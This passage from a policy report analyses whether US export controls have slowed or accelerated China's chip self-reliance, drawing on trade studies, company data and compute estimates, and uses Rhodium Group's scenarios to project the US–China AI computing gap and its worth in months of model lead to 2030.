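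| Case | Main state instruments | Funded since | Gap in late 2026 | Still from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory (DRAM) | shareholdings by Hefei and the Big Fund | 2016 | 7–10% of world revenue; CXMT claims parity in its newest process | lithography machines and many other tools |
| Etching and deposition tools | 02 project, Big Fund, quota for new factories | 2008 | 40% of Chinese purchases in 2025, probably mostly for older nodes | valves, pumps, power generators |
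| High-bandwidth memory | state shares in CXMT, Big Fund money for bonding tools | 2016 (CXMT) | two to five years; 20–30% of output usable | stockpiled Korean stacks, tools |
| AI accelerators | Big Fund shares in SMIC and chip designers, rules for buyers | 2014 | Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 times the TPP of the Ascend 950 | memory, tools, some Taiwanese dies |
| Design software | research grants, such as Shenzhen's | – | usable for mature processes only | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA programs |
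| DUV lithography | 863 Program, 02 project, a state-owned maker | 2002 | about five immersion machines in testing | nearly all machines in use, some critical parts |
| EUV lithography | secret project that Huawei coordinates | 2015 or 2021 | a prototype that has printed no known chip | optics, salvaged parts, photoresist |

### Why some gaps narrowed first

The length of the funding does not explain this order. The state began paying for lithography machines fourteen years before CXMT existed.

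A better explanation is whether a company can sell a mediocre product and improve it in small steps. The cleanest comparison is within one company, SMEE, which sold its simpler packaging machines but found almost no buyers for its 90 nm machine. Etching tools can also be used for easy work first.

State funding seems to help more when a product's flaws cost the maker money than when they cost the customer money. CXMT's early DDR5 chips were large, which raised the company's costs but made little difference to customers whose computers worked, and state shareholders could cover the company's loss. A poor lithography machine ruins the customer's wafers, and a grant to the machine's maker doesn't cover that loss.

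Unwritten know-how probably matters too, but its importance is hard to test because people tend to infer how much of it a product needs from how long rivals take to copy the product. A more independent sign is whether a project needs the original engineers, as the Shenzhen EUV project apparently did. Making memory also takes a great deal of know-how, but CXMT presumably learned much of it by running its own factories at high volume. Know-how may therefore be the biggest obstacle for companies that have no customers, and so no production to learn from.

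CXMT and SMIC could expand because they could buy foreign tools, but Chinese toolmakers lost orders as a result. Foreign competition alone can't explain SMEE's failure, though, because AMEC and Naura grew while Lam Research and Applied Materials kept selling etching tools in China.

Pressure on buyers explains the least so far. Computer makers bought CXMT's memory willingly during a worldwide shortage. Chinese suppliers already had about 40% of the etching and deposition market when the 50% quota for domestic tools became public in December 2025, though officials may have applied the quota earlier. Beijing did push companies towards domestic AI chips, but customers now want more chips from Huawei than the company can make.

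Seven cases are too few to separate four explanations, especially since products that are hard to improve in small steps usually also require more know-how. Huawei's history comes a little closer to isolating the effect of a cut-off. After losing TSMC, Huawei built up Chinese toolmakers, while chipmakers that could still buy from ASML avoided domestic lithography machines. Huawei and those chipmakers had access to the same national programmes. But Huawei is also unusually rich and well connected, and a weaker company might have shrunk instead.

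### The argument that controls speed up self-reliance

Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, thinks the controls have done to Chinese AI companies in general what the loss of TSMC did to Huawei. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with corporate supporters. Five years ago, he writes, these companies overwhelmingly relied on American technology and built their software around Nvidia's CUDA. In his account, the controls made future supplies too uncertain to plan a billion-dollar business around, because the next rule might ban the chips. So the companies turned to Huawei, which expanded its research and production. Software tools and networking equipment for domestic chips followed.

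State funding strengthens this mechanism. Beijing could pay for laboratories and factories, but it struggled to find them customers because, as the 2018 newspaper series reported, Chinese buyers trusted foreign products more. If Castro is right, the US controls pushed those buyers toward Chinese suppliers.

Castro concedes that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept worse technology, but he thinks this is not worth it if the result is a stronger competitor. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Chinese state media have also argued that the controls help Chinese suppliers, and both have an interest in ending them.

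In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo makes the stronger claim that the controls have "demonstrably accelerated" the development of Chinese alternatives. Triolo is a partner at a consultancy and a fellow at the Asia Society. He points to better Chinese AI models, rapid replacement of foreign suppliers and coordinated national investment. These all came after the controls, but that doesn't show that the controls caused them.

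Wessner (2026) takes a milder position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He recommends that Washington combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in domestic innovation. That advice could be right even if the controls have not sped up the reduction in China's dependencies.

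*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warned that restricting AI chips gives China a stronger incentive to build a supply chain free of American technology, though it said doing so would be "incredibly challenging". CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* gives an earlier example from the early 2000s, when Washington tried to limit Chinese access to fast processors and some officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind". One result, according to CSIS, was that China tried harder to build its own chip industry. Even so, Chinese industry still imported processors in 2018.

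The controls may also be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with limited computing power, according to a Brookings article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). They counted forks, which are copies of a software project that developers make in order to use or change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

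The difference is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks, and it was largest around controls that directly limited computing power. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards compression and other ways of running models efficiently. But ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and enthusiasm for language models may have grown faster in China for reasons unrelated to the controls. The study is also about software, and better software does not replace a missing tool or memory chip.

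### What was already under way

China was funding its chip industry and setting targets for it before the US imposed the controls. The 02 project dates from 2008, the Big Fund from 2014 and the 70% target for domestic chips from 2015. So the controls did not start the drive for self-reliance, but they could still have sped it up.

The fund's capital is ambiguous evidence on this point. Phase II was 47% larger than Phase I, and Phase III is 69% larger than Phase II, so the bigger increase came after the October 2022 controls. But Phase II raised 204 billion yuan less than five years before Phase III began, which works out to about 44 billion a year. Phase III will receive only 34 billion a year if shareholders spread their payments over ten years. Phase II also began a few months after the US added Huawei to the Entity List, so even the earlier increase may have been partly a response to US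 restrictions.

Market shares don't show a clear break either. By the House committee's estimates, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and Goujon and colleagues' figures imply about 25% in 2026:

2020 to 2023: 8 percentage points, or a 2.3-fold increase

2023 to 2026: 11 percentage points, or a 1.8-fold increase

The gain was faster after 2023 in percentage points but slower relative to the starting level. The figures come from different sources and the earlier period includes all of 2023, so they cannot rule out a moderate acceleration. But they are strong evidence that Chinese toolmakers were already making progress before the controls.

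McGuire argues that tool controls have kept SMIC at 7 nm, which Nvidia last used for its 2020 A100. SMIC has since moved somewhat beyond 7 nm, but slowly. If he is right, the state is funding factories that cannot use the money well, and more customers for Huawei would not fix that.

### What trade data show

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most detailed statistical study of the controls. It examines monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024, in 32 product categories that include 17 kinds of equipment and 13 kinds of chips. It covers four sets of controls on sales to all of China, starting in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, when BIS's October 2023 package took effect.

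A simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the controls with everything else that happened in those years, including a pandemic and a chip shortage. Bonnet and colleagues therefore used a triple difference:

effect = (targeted goods − other goods, to China) − (targeted goods − other goods, to the rest of the world)

Each term is a change in exports after the controls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exports to China grew by 50% for targeted tools and 20% for other chip-related goods, while exports of both to the rest of the world grew by 10%. The estimated effect would be roughly 30 percentage points. The actual model uses logarithms and also allows for differences between exporters.

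| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the controls | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | −22% | −39% to 0% |
| American tools | +19% | −5% to +49% |
| Other countries' chips | 0% | −12% to +14% |
| Other countries' tools | +66% | +38% to +100% |

The ranges are based on the study's standard errors. Only the last result is clearly different from zero, but an alternative method that excludes months without trade gives a larger and more certain 36% fall in American chip exports.

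The fall in American chip exports may look small for a policy that people call a blockade. Bonnet and colleagues convert it into an equivalent export tax by dividing it by the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1%, which they assume to be 5:

21.6% ÷ 5 ≈ 4.3%

Customs categories combine AI accelerators with ordinary processors that anyone may sell to China, so a complete ban on a few products will look like a small tax on the whole category.

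Tool exports to China rose by 139% from the European Union, 94% from Singapore and 65% from Japan, but fell by 38% from Taiwan. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, a short version of the study, concludes that unilateral controls may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them.

Foreign tool sales to China rose under the American tool controls, so the first companies to gain from the controls included ASML and Tokyo Electron. This weakens the claim that the controls drove Chinese factories to domestic toolmakers, since that should have reduced foreign sales. The study also weakens the other side's claim that the controls deprived China of tools in those years, because China's total tool imports increased.

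The estimate of 66% is probably too high as a measure of lasting redirection. China was building many factories at the time, and a triple difference cannot fully separate the effect of the controls from that of a Chinese decision to buy more of these tools. When Bonnet and colleagues allow for changes in demand for broader groups of products, the effect drops to 37%. Chinese companies also bought early because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to introduce their own controls. The effect was 28% for the controls of October 2022 and 74% for those of November 2023, by which time the two allies had begun introducing theirs. The fall in China's share of ASML's sales in 2026 fits this explanation, since companies that bought machines early will buy fewer later.

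The study provides less evidence about Chinese production. It reports that China's share of world chip output rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023 and suggests that this was mainly because new factories opened. A chip factory usually takes two years or more to build and equip, so most of these must have been planned before October 2022. That supports the reply to Castro, but the figure includes every kind of chip, so it does not show whether China's most advanced production sped up or slowed down.

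Chinese exports of targeted tools fell by about 47% after the controls, by the study's estimate, which has a wide margin of error. Triolo writes that the controls have made leading Chinese toolmakers more competitive outside China. Both could be true if foreign-owned factories in China account for the fall, or if the toolmakers' success abroad is more recent. More likely, Chinese toolmakers were still selling nearly everything at home during the study period.

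The paper mistakenly lists the high-bandwidth memory controls and about 140 Entity List additions among the November 2023 measures. BIS introduced them in December 2024, after the trade data end, so the paper does not measure their effect.

### Studies of companies, and a model

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers cut ties with those customers, as the rules intended. They also became less likely to start selling to other Chinese companies, probably because they feared that their goods would end up with a restricted company.

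This broader retreat helps the acceleration argument, since a Chinese company can lose its American supplier without appearing on any list and then has to look for another. The new supplier need not be Chinese, though. The American suppliers lost profits, market value and jobs. Triolo cites those losses as evidence against the controls, but they don't show whether Chinese companies advanced faster.

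Bonnet and colleagues summarise two further studies. Ando and co-authors found that Japan's exports of high-end chips to China fell significantly after the United States added Huawei to the Entity List, so American controls can restrict an ally's companies even when the ally has not adopted similar ones. Anwar reports that targeted Chinese companies that relied on American imports became more innovative, while American suppliers of the targeted products became less innovative.

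Anwar's result is the closest thing to direct evidence for Castro's claim, but it has two problems. First, Washington tends to target companies that are already promising, and Beijing tends to help them afterwards, so their later success may partly reflect that promise and that help. Second, the controls also affect the unlisted companies that such studies use for comparison. If every Chinese chip company began investing more in October 2022 because it might be listed next, a comparison of listed and unlisted companies would miss that increase. A study of companies can therefore show no effect when chip development has sped up across the country, or a large effect when money and engineers have merely moved from unlisted companies to listed ones.

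Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon, Oh and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire. Such a model works out how governments and companies would respond to each other, given assumed goals and costs. It can show that controls could backfire even if everyone acts sensibly, and under which assumptions, but not whether the October 2022 rule was strict enough to backfire. That depends on the actual costs of switching suppliers and the chances that Chinese projects succeed.

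Cold War export controls don't provide the missing comparison either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Hoover Institution study that found no "substantial evidence" that those controls had a significant effect on Soviet technology. But Soviet industry had far fewer commercial ties to the West to lose than Chinese industry does, so the same policy might affect China more, whether by slowing its progress or speeding it up.

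The controls have also made the question harder to answer. Triolo points out that American companies had to withdraw staff from advanced Chinese factories, so they know much less about what happens there.

### Controls on chips and controls on tools

Castro writes mostly about AI chips and McGuire's reply depends on tools. A simple calculation shows why they can both be partly right. Suppose a company is deciding whether to pay for a domestic substitute:

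expected benefit = chance that the project succeeds × chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off

Say that the project costs 2 billion yuan and a cut-off would cost the company 10 billion. These numbers and the percentages below are invented:

| Situation | Chance of success | Chance of a cut-off | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 50% | 10% | 0.5 billion yuan |
| Controls on chips | 50% | 80% | 4 billion yuan |
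| Controls on chips and tools | 20% | 80% | 1.6 billion yuan |

Without controls, the project needs a subsidy of 1.5 billion yuan. Controls on chips make it worth doing without a subsidy. Adding controls on tools makes it less likely to succeed, so it needs a subsidy again, but only 0.4 billion yuan. The Chinese state would gladly pay that, and the project would go ahead with an 80% chance of failing. Measures of China's effort such as funding, new companies or orders would show an acceleration, while a count of finished chips might show a delay.

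The same tool controls have the opposite effect on a Chinese toolmaker because they remove its competitors. They make its customers more willing to test its machines, and they do not reduce its own chance of success unless they also cover the foreign parts it needs. How much they speed up its progress depends on whether Chinese factories can buy from another foreign supplier instead. Between 2022 and 2024 they often could, which probably explains the large increase in European and Japanese sales in the trade data. Tool controls that allies do not share therefore delay China less and also do less to speed up its toolmakers' progress.

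High-bandwidth memory is perhaps the strongest evidence that the controls sped up China's progress. CXMT has begun making HBM3E, though its low yield makes the memory expensive. It would probably have found few buyers if the December 2024 control had not cut off Samsung's supply. But the same control limited Huawei's output, and the worldwide memory shortage also helped CXMT by giving it the profits to pay for a new production line.

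Both Washington and Beijing have restricted American AI chips, so it is hard to tell how much the US controls sped up China's shift to domestic ones. Castro acknowledges that Chinese agencies oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington allows it, and sees this as a result of the controls. The timing gives him some support, because Chinese officials began urging companies to avoid the H20 only after the Trump administration had banned it for three months. But Beijing had wanted a 70% domestic share since 2015, and might have done the same even without the controls once Huawei's chips were good enough.

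McGuire thought in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. Washington then approved the H200, and Beijing still let only small numbers into the mainland, so he was probably wrong. Castro's claim that much of China's computing power is idle is also hard to reconcile with the tripling of H200 server prices. Some idle machines may be too old or too scattered for the work companies want to do.

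Huawei benefits from its protected market. It can raise prices, and its customers find software faults that no laboratory test would reveal. This adds few chips in the short run because memory limits Huawei's output. The extra revenue and experience should matter more once CXMT can supply enough memory. By then, renewed sales of Nvidia chips might take few customers from Huawei, since Beijing would still decide how many could enter the country.

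## Estimates of the US–China computing gap to 2030

Analysts estimate China's total computing power by counting the chips that Chinese companies have made, imported, smuggled or rented abroad, and multiplying the number of each type by that chip's performance. Most give the result in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as half an H100.

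### Counting China's chips

In April 2026 the newsletter article ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source of chips | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
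| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has only 15% of an H100's speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100 equivalents. This conversion undervalues the H20 for answering users' questions, where its fast memory matters more. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted chips without converting them and projected 14.3 million for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one that makes the gap look much smaller than it is.

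Smuggling is hard to count because only some of it comes to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted by the end of 2025, then adjusts for undetected cases and for allegations that may be wrong. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The two methods give 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because the detection rate is uncertain. If investigators and journalists find 10% of smuggled chips instead of 80%, the same known cases imply eight times as many chips.

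One new case can also change the estimate. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of a scheme worth about $2.5 billion.

Cloud companies do not say how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put rented computing at a fifth of China's supply. The April estimate was more than a third, but the two are not comparable because the November one used a new model. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites Institute for Progress figures of nearly a quarter for renting and a fifth for smuggling. Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that the rented share might have risen to a third in 2027 without the November rule.

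The April total can be roughly checked in two ways. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need and also got 2.8 million, though with more guesswork. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the table's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

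ChinaTalk compares its total with a worldwide stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. If the United States still had the 75% share that Epoch AI estimated for April 2025, the ratio was

(20 million × 0.75) ÷ 2.8 million ≈ 5.4

### Yearly production

The gap in new production is much wider. McGuire compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. In his high case, Huawei's chip output doubles or slightly more than doubles each year, reaching 4 million in 2027, but its computing output as a share of Nvidia's falls from about 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his median case, with half as many Huawei chips, the share starts below 3% and falls to 1%.

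McGuire assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and that its output grows by 50% a year. He also assumes that a new generation makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. By 2027 Nvidia would be making about 10.1 million chips a year, of which 8.1 million would be Rubins:

Huawei: 4 million × 8,000 = 32 billion TPP

Nvidia's Rubins: 8.1 million × 140,000 ≈ 1,130 billion TPP

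Huawei's share is below 3% even when counting only part of Nvidia's output. Making more chips would help Huawei, but Nvidia is also making more chips, and each one is faster.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that opposes selling advanced chips to China, compares the two countries rather than two companies. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts Chinese output at 1–4% of American output in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026, provided Washington and its allies maintain and strengthen their controls on chipmaking tools. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) cites the IFP figures for 2026 as 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 equivalents from Huawei and 6.89 million from the United States, or 43 to 111 times as many. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites public estimates of a gap of at least 20 times in 2025 and 50 times in 2026.

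IFP's range for Huawei now looks too low. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips amounts to 13.9 billion TPP, equivalent to about 257,000 B300s, which would reduce the ratio to 27. One likely reason for the difference is that half of those chips are 950PRs, which seem not to use high-bandwidth memory.

Number formats also account for some of the uncertainty. Nvidia's newer chips run faster with 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 8-bit. IFP estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 49 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China if developers used 4-bit arithmetic fully, but 21 times as much if they stayed with 8-bit. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no leading developer that had trained large models at full 4-bit speed.

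The production ratio can be 27 or more while the supply ratio is about 5 because two thirds of the Chinese supply in ChinaTalk's table comes from foreign chips. If China lost access to new foreign chips, the supply ratio would gradually rise toward the production ratio as old chips wore out. Licensed imports could instead lower the supply ratio. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029. Only a small fraction of that number has reached the mainland so far.

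### Rhodium Group's scenarios

On 2 December 2026 Rhodium Group published two scenarios that compare all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms. In the looser one, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how much China manages to expand its own chip production:

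| Policy | Gap in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production | Weak ÷ strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times | 1.7 |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times | 3.4 |

If China's own programmes succeed, the US–China computing gap shrinks by a factor of 1.7 under looser export controls and 3.4 under stricter ones. The effect of stricter controls therefore depends more on whether those programmes succeed.

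To see why, set American computing power in 2030 at 100 in all four cases. China's computing power is then

looser policy: 100 ÷ 5 = 20, or 100 ÷ 3 ≈ 33

stricter policy: 100 ÷ 17 ≈ 6, or 100 ÷ 5 = 20

Strong domestic production adds 13 or 14 units under either policy, which is a useful addition to a supply of 20 but more than triples a supply of 6.

Strict enforcement removes about 14 units of Chinese computing power, which widens the gap by a factor of 3.4 if Chinese production is weak but only 1.7 if it is strong. China ends up behind by a factor of 5 under either loose controls with weak production or strict controls with strong production, so in these scenarios a successful expansion of Chinese production offsets the effect of strict enforcement.

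Rhodium's rounding does not change the result. If each ratio is off by up to half a point, the first factor lies between 1.3 and 2.2 and the second between 3.0 and 3.9. The result depends on American construction being the same in every case. If a shortage of money or electricity led American companies to build half as much, all four gaps would halve, but the two factors would stay the same.

Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and advisers with opposing views gain and lose influence in the White House.

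### Later EUV, better yield or more memory

A delay in Chinese EUV machines would hardly change the 2030 estimates, because even insiders expect no more than a first working chip by then. Any scenario in which China does well by 2030 therefore has to rely on DUV machines, better yields and more memory.

Memory could make a large difference. Suppose that half of China's 6 units under strict controls and weak production are domestic chips whose number is limited by memory, and that CXMT's yield had been 70% instead of 25% throughout. The domestic half would be 2.8 times as large:

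3 + 3 × 2.8 ≈ 11 units

The gap would fall from 17 to about 9. Under looser controls, the same improvement would raise the total from 20 units to 25 and reduce the gap only from 5 to 4. The effect would be smaller if the yield improved late, because most of the chips in use in 2030 would already exist.

Better yields at SMIC would help less at first, because Huawei can't finish more accelerators without more memory. Halving the number of defects would give about 50% more working Ascend 950 dies per wafer, and Huawei could use the extra silicon to put larger processors beside the same memory. SMIC also seems to have spare wafers. Patel and colleagues expected its capacity at 7 nm and below to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and thought 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month.

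Even partial success by China would substantially reduce the gap. If China achieved only half of the 14-unit increase under strict controls, it would have 13 units and the gap would fall from 17 to less than 8, three quarters of the way to the 5 it would reach with the full increase.

### What a computing lead is worth in months

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an IFP finding that a 16-fold advantage in training computing power implies a lead of about 13 months, so a 17-fold gap doesn't mean that American models are 17 times better. A 16-fold increase in 13 months is about 13-fold a year. McGuire puts the growth in computing power for leading training runs at 4.2-fold a year, so better algorithms and data would have to contribute about another threefold a year, which is plausible.

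If progress continues at the same rate, each doubling of the gap is worth the same number of months:

lead in months = 13 × log(gap) ÷ log(16)

IFP also finds that Chinese developers recover roughly half of the lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Applied to Rhodium's ratios, the formula gives:

| Gap in computing power | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half |
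|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 12 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 17 times | 13 months | 7 months |

The two extremes of Rhodium's 2030 outcomes are thus only about eight months apart without distillation and four months apart with it. These figures are rough because a country's total computing power differs from what its best laboratory uses for training. If growth in computing power slowed, the same computing gap would equal more months.

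For the April gap of 5.4 times, the formula gives a lag of eight months without distillation and four with it. The observed lag is in between. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between a leading Chinese model, GLM 5.3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and says the lag could grow to nine months. The models look closer on other measures. On Arena, where people choose the answer they prefer, the best American model led by only about 2.7% in March 2026, according to Heffernan.

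Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues against the controls on the grounds that Chinese models, once 12 to 14 months behind American ones, had come within two or three months by the spring of 2026, while Washington was tightening the controls. This is good evidence that the controls as enforced did not preserve a long lead, but weaker evidence about controls that actually deny access. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of having used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China could get only by smuggling or renting.

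The November rule should provide a better test. Reuters reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, might slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot said that without overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year (both cited in Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Companies have reason to blame delays on sanctions, but Tencent's president also told analysts that training of its models would slow.

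ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, the rule would delay growth in China's computing supply for the most advanced training by a little more than a month for every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power it blocks. Its headline estimate of a six-month delay therefore corresponds to blocking somewhat more than half of that rented power. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in model quality.

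### Copying and efficiency

Developers give a model its basic abilities in pre-training, which takes a very large amount of computing power, then refine it for particular tasks in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between major releases, while limits on remote access affect the large pre-training runs.

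In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, the US lead moves towards the longer estimates in the table, even if the number of chips stays the same.

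More efficient methods could shorten the US lead instead. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, DeepSeek's cheap models won support for this argument in early 2025. American companies can copy published methods, so a new method would shorten the lead only if Chinese developers kept it secret or benefited more from it, or if extra computing power no longer helped much.

DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, after failing to complete an earlier model on them (Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). Success would show that the chips can handle large-scale training, but it would not increase their supply.

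### One large cluster or wide use

CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. If five American companies shared the country's computing power equally and China gave all of its computing power to one laboratory, a 17-fold national gap would become a 3.4-fold gap between laboratories. No government would go that far, because it would leave no chips to run models for anyone else, but China could concentrate its chips more than it does.

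Clusters built on Chinese chips are still small by American standards. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia would match about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. McGuire put xAI's Colossus in Memphis, then the largest AI data centre, at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s in late 2025, more than three times as much. CSIS also expects concentrating chips to work only for a while, since a single leading model might need millions of them by 2030.

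How widely a country can use AI depends on its total computing power. IFP notes that more computing power lets a country support more AI companies, answer more questions and give its models longer to work on each one. Goujon and colleagues think China is competing mainly to get its AI widely used, by offering cheap models that anyone can download and adapt. Beijing wants AI agents, applications and devices to exceed 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though the targets are vague.

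China could gain much of the economic benefit of AI while remaining several months behind at the frontier, because uses such as inspecting factory parts with a small model do not require the best model. But serving hundreds of millions of people also takes many chips, and a distilled or stolen model needs as much computing power to run as any other model of its size.

### Whether a short lead could be decisive

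A lead of several months would matter much more if AI systems took over improving AI, which Rhodium Group calls recursive self-improvement. Laboratories already use AI to write code and optimise chips, but models cannot yet build their successors without human help.

Rhodium reports that Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think full AI self-improvement could be months away and could give the leader a lasting advantage. They therefore want the United States to use its lead in computing power now, and think it can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a commanding lead for democracies, while inaction would leave China close to the frontier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies see self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI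 development, and think tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Both companies have a commercial interest in their positions, because Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

To illustrate their disagreement, suppose the United States is 12 months ahead when its models become good enough to double the speed of AI research. In the 12 months before China reaches the same level, American laboratories make as much progress as previously took two years. If Chinese research then doubles in speed too, China is still 12 months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled.

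The lead would grow further if faster research required more computing power, because Chinese laboratories could then run fewer AI researchers and experiments. It would shrink if Chinese developers could copy the results, and they would have more reason to steal them. Whether the lead became decisive would depend on what the United States could do in those months that China could not later undo, such as building cyber defences that Chinese models could not get past.

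Asia Society doubts that any such finish line exists, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years before the Soviet Union built its own bomb. Even that lead was longer than any in the table. But the comparison is limited because the first atomic bombs did not help American scientists design the next ones.

The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period for AI-driven research to be 2027 and 2028. It thinks China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and that strict enforcement extended to key equipment and components could delay Chinese chip independence until the late 2030s. If it is right about the crucial period, Rhodium's most important figures are the gaps of 7 and 12 in 2027, which depend mainly on renting, smuggling and licences. Most of China's spending on new factories and lithography would produce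 results too late to matter. If AI progress is more gradual, the gap from 2030 onwards and the performance of China's own factories matter more.
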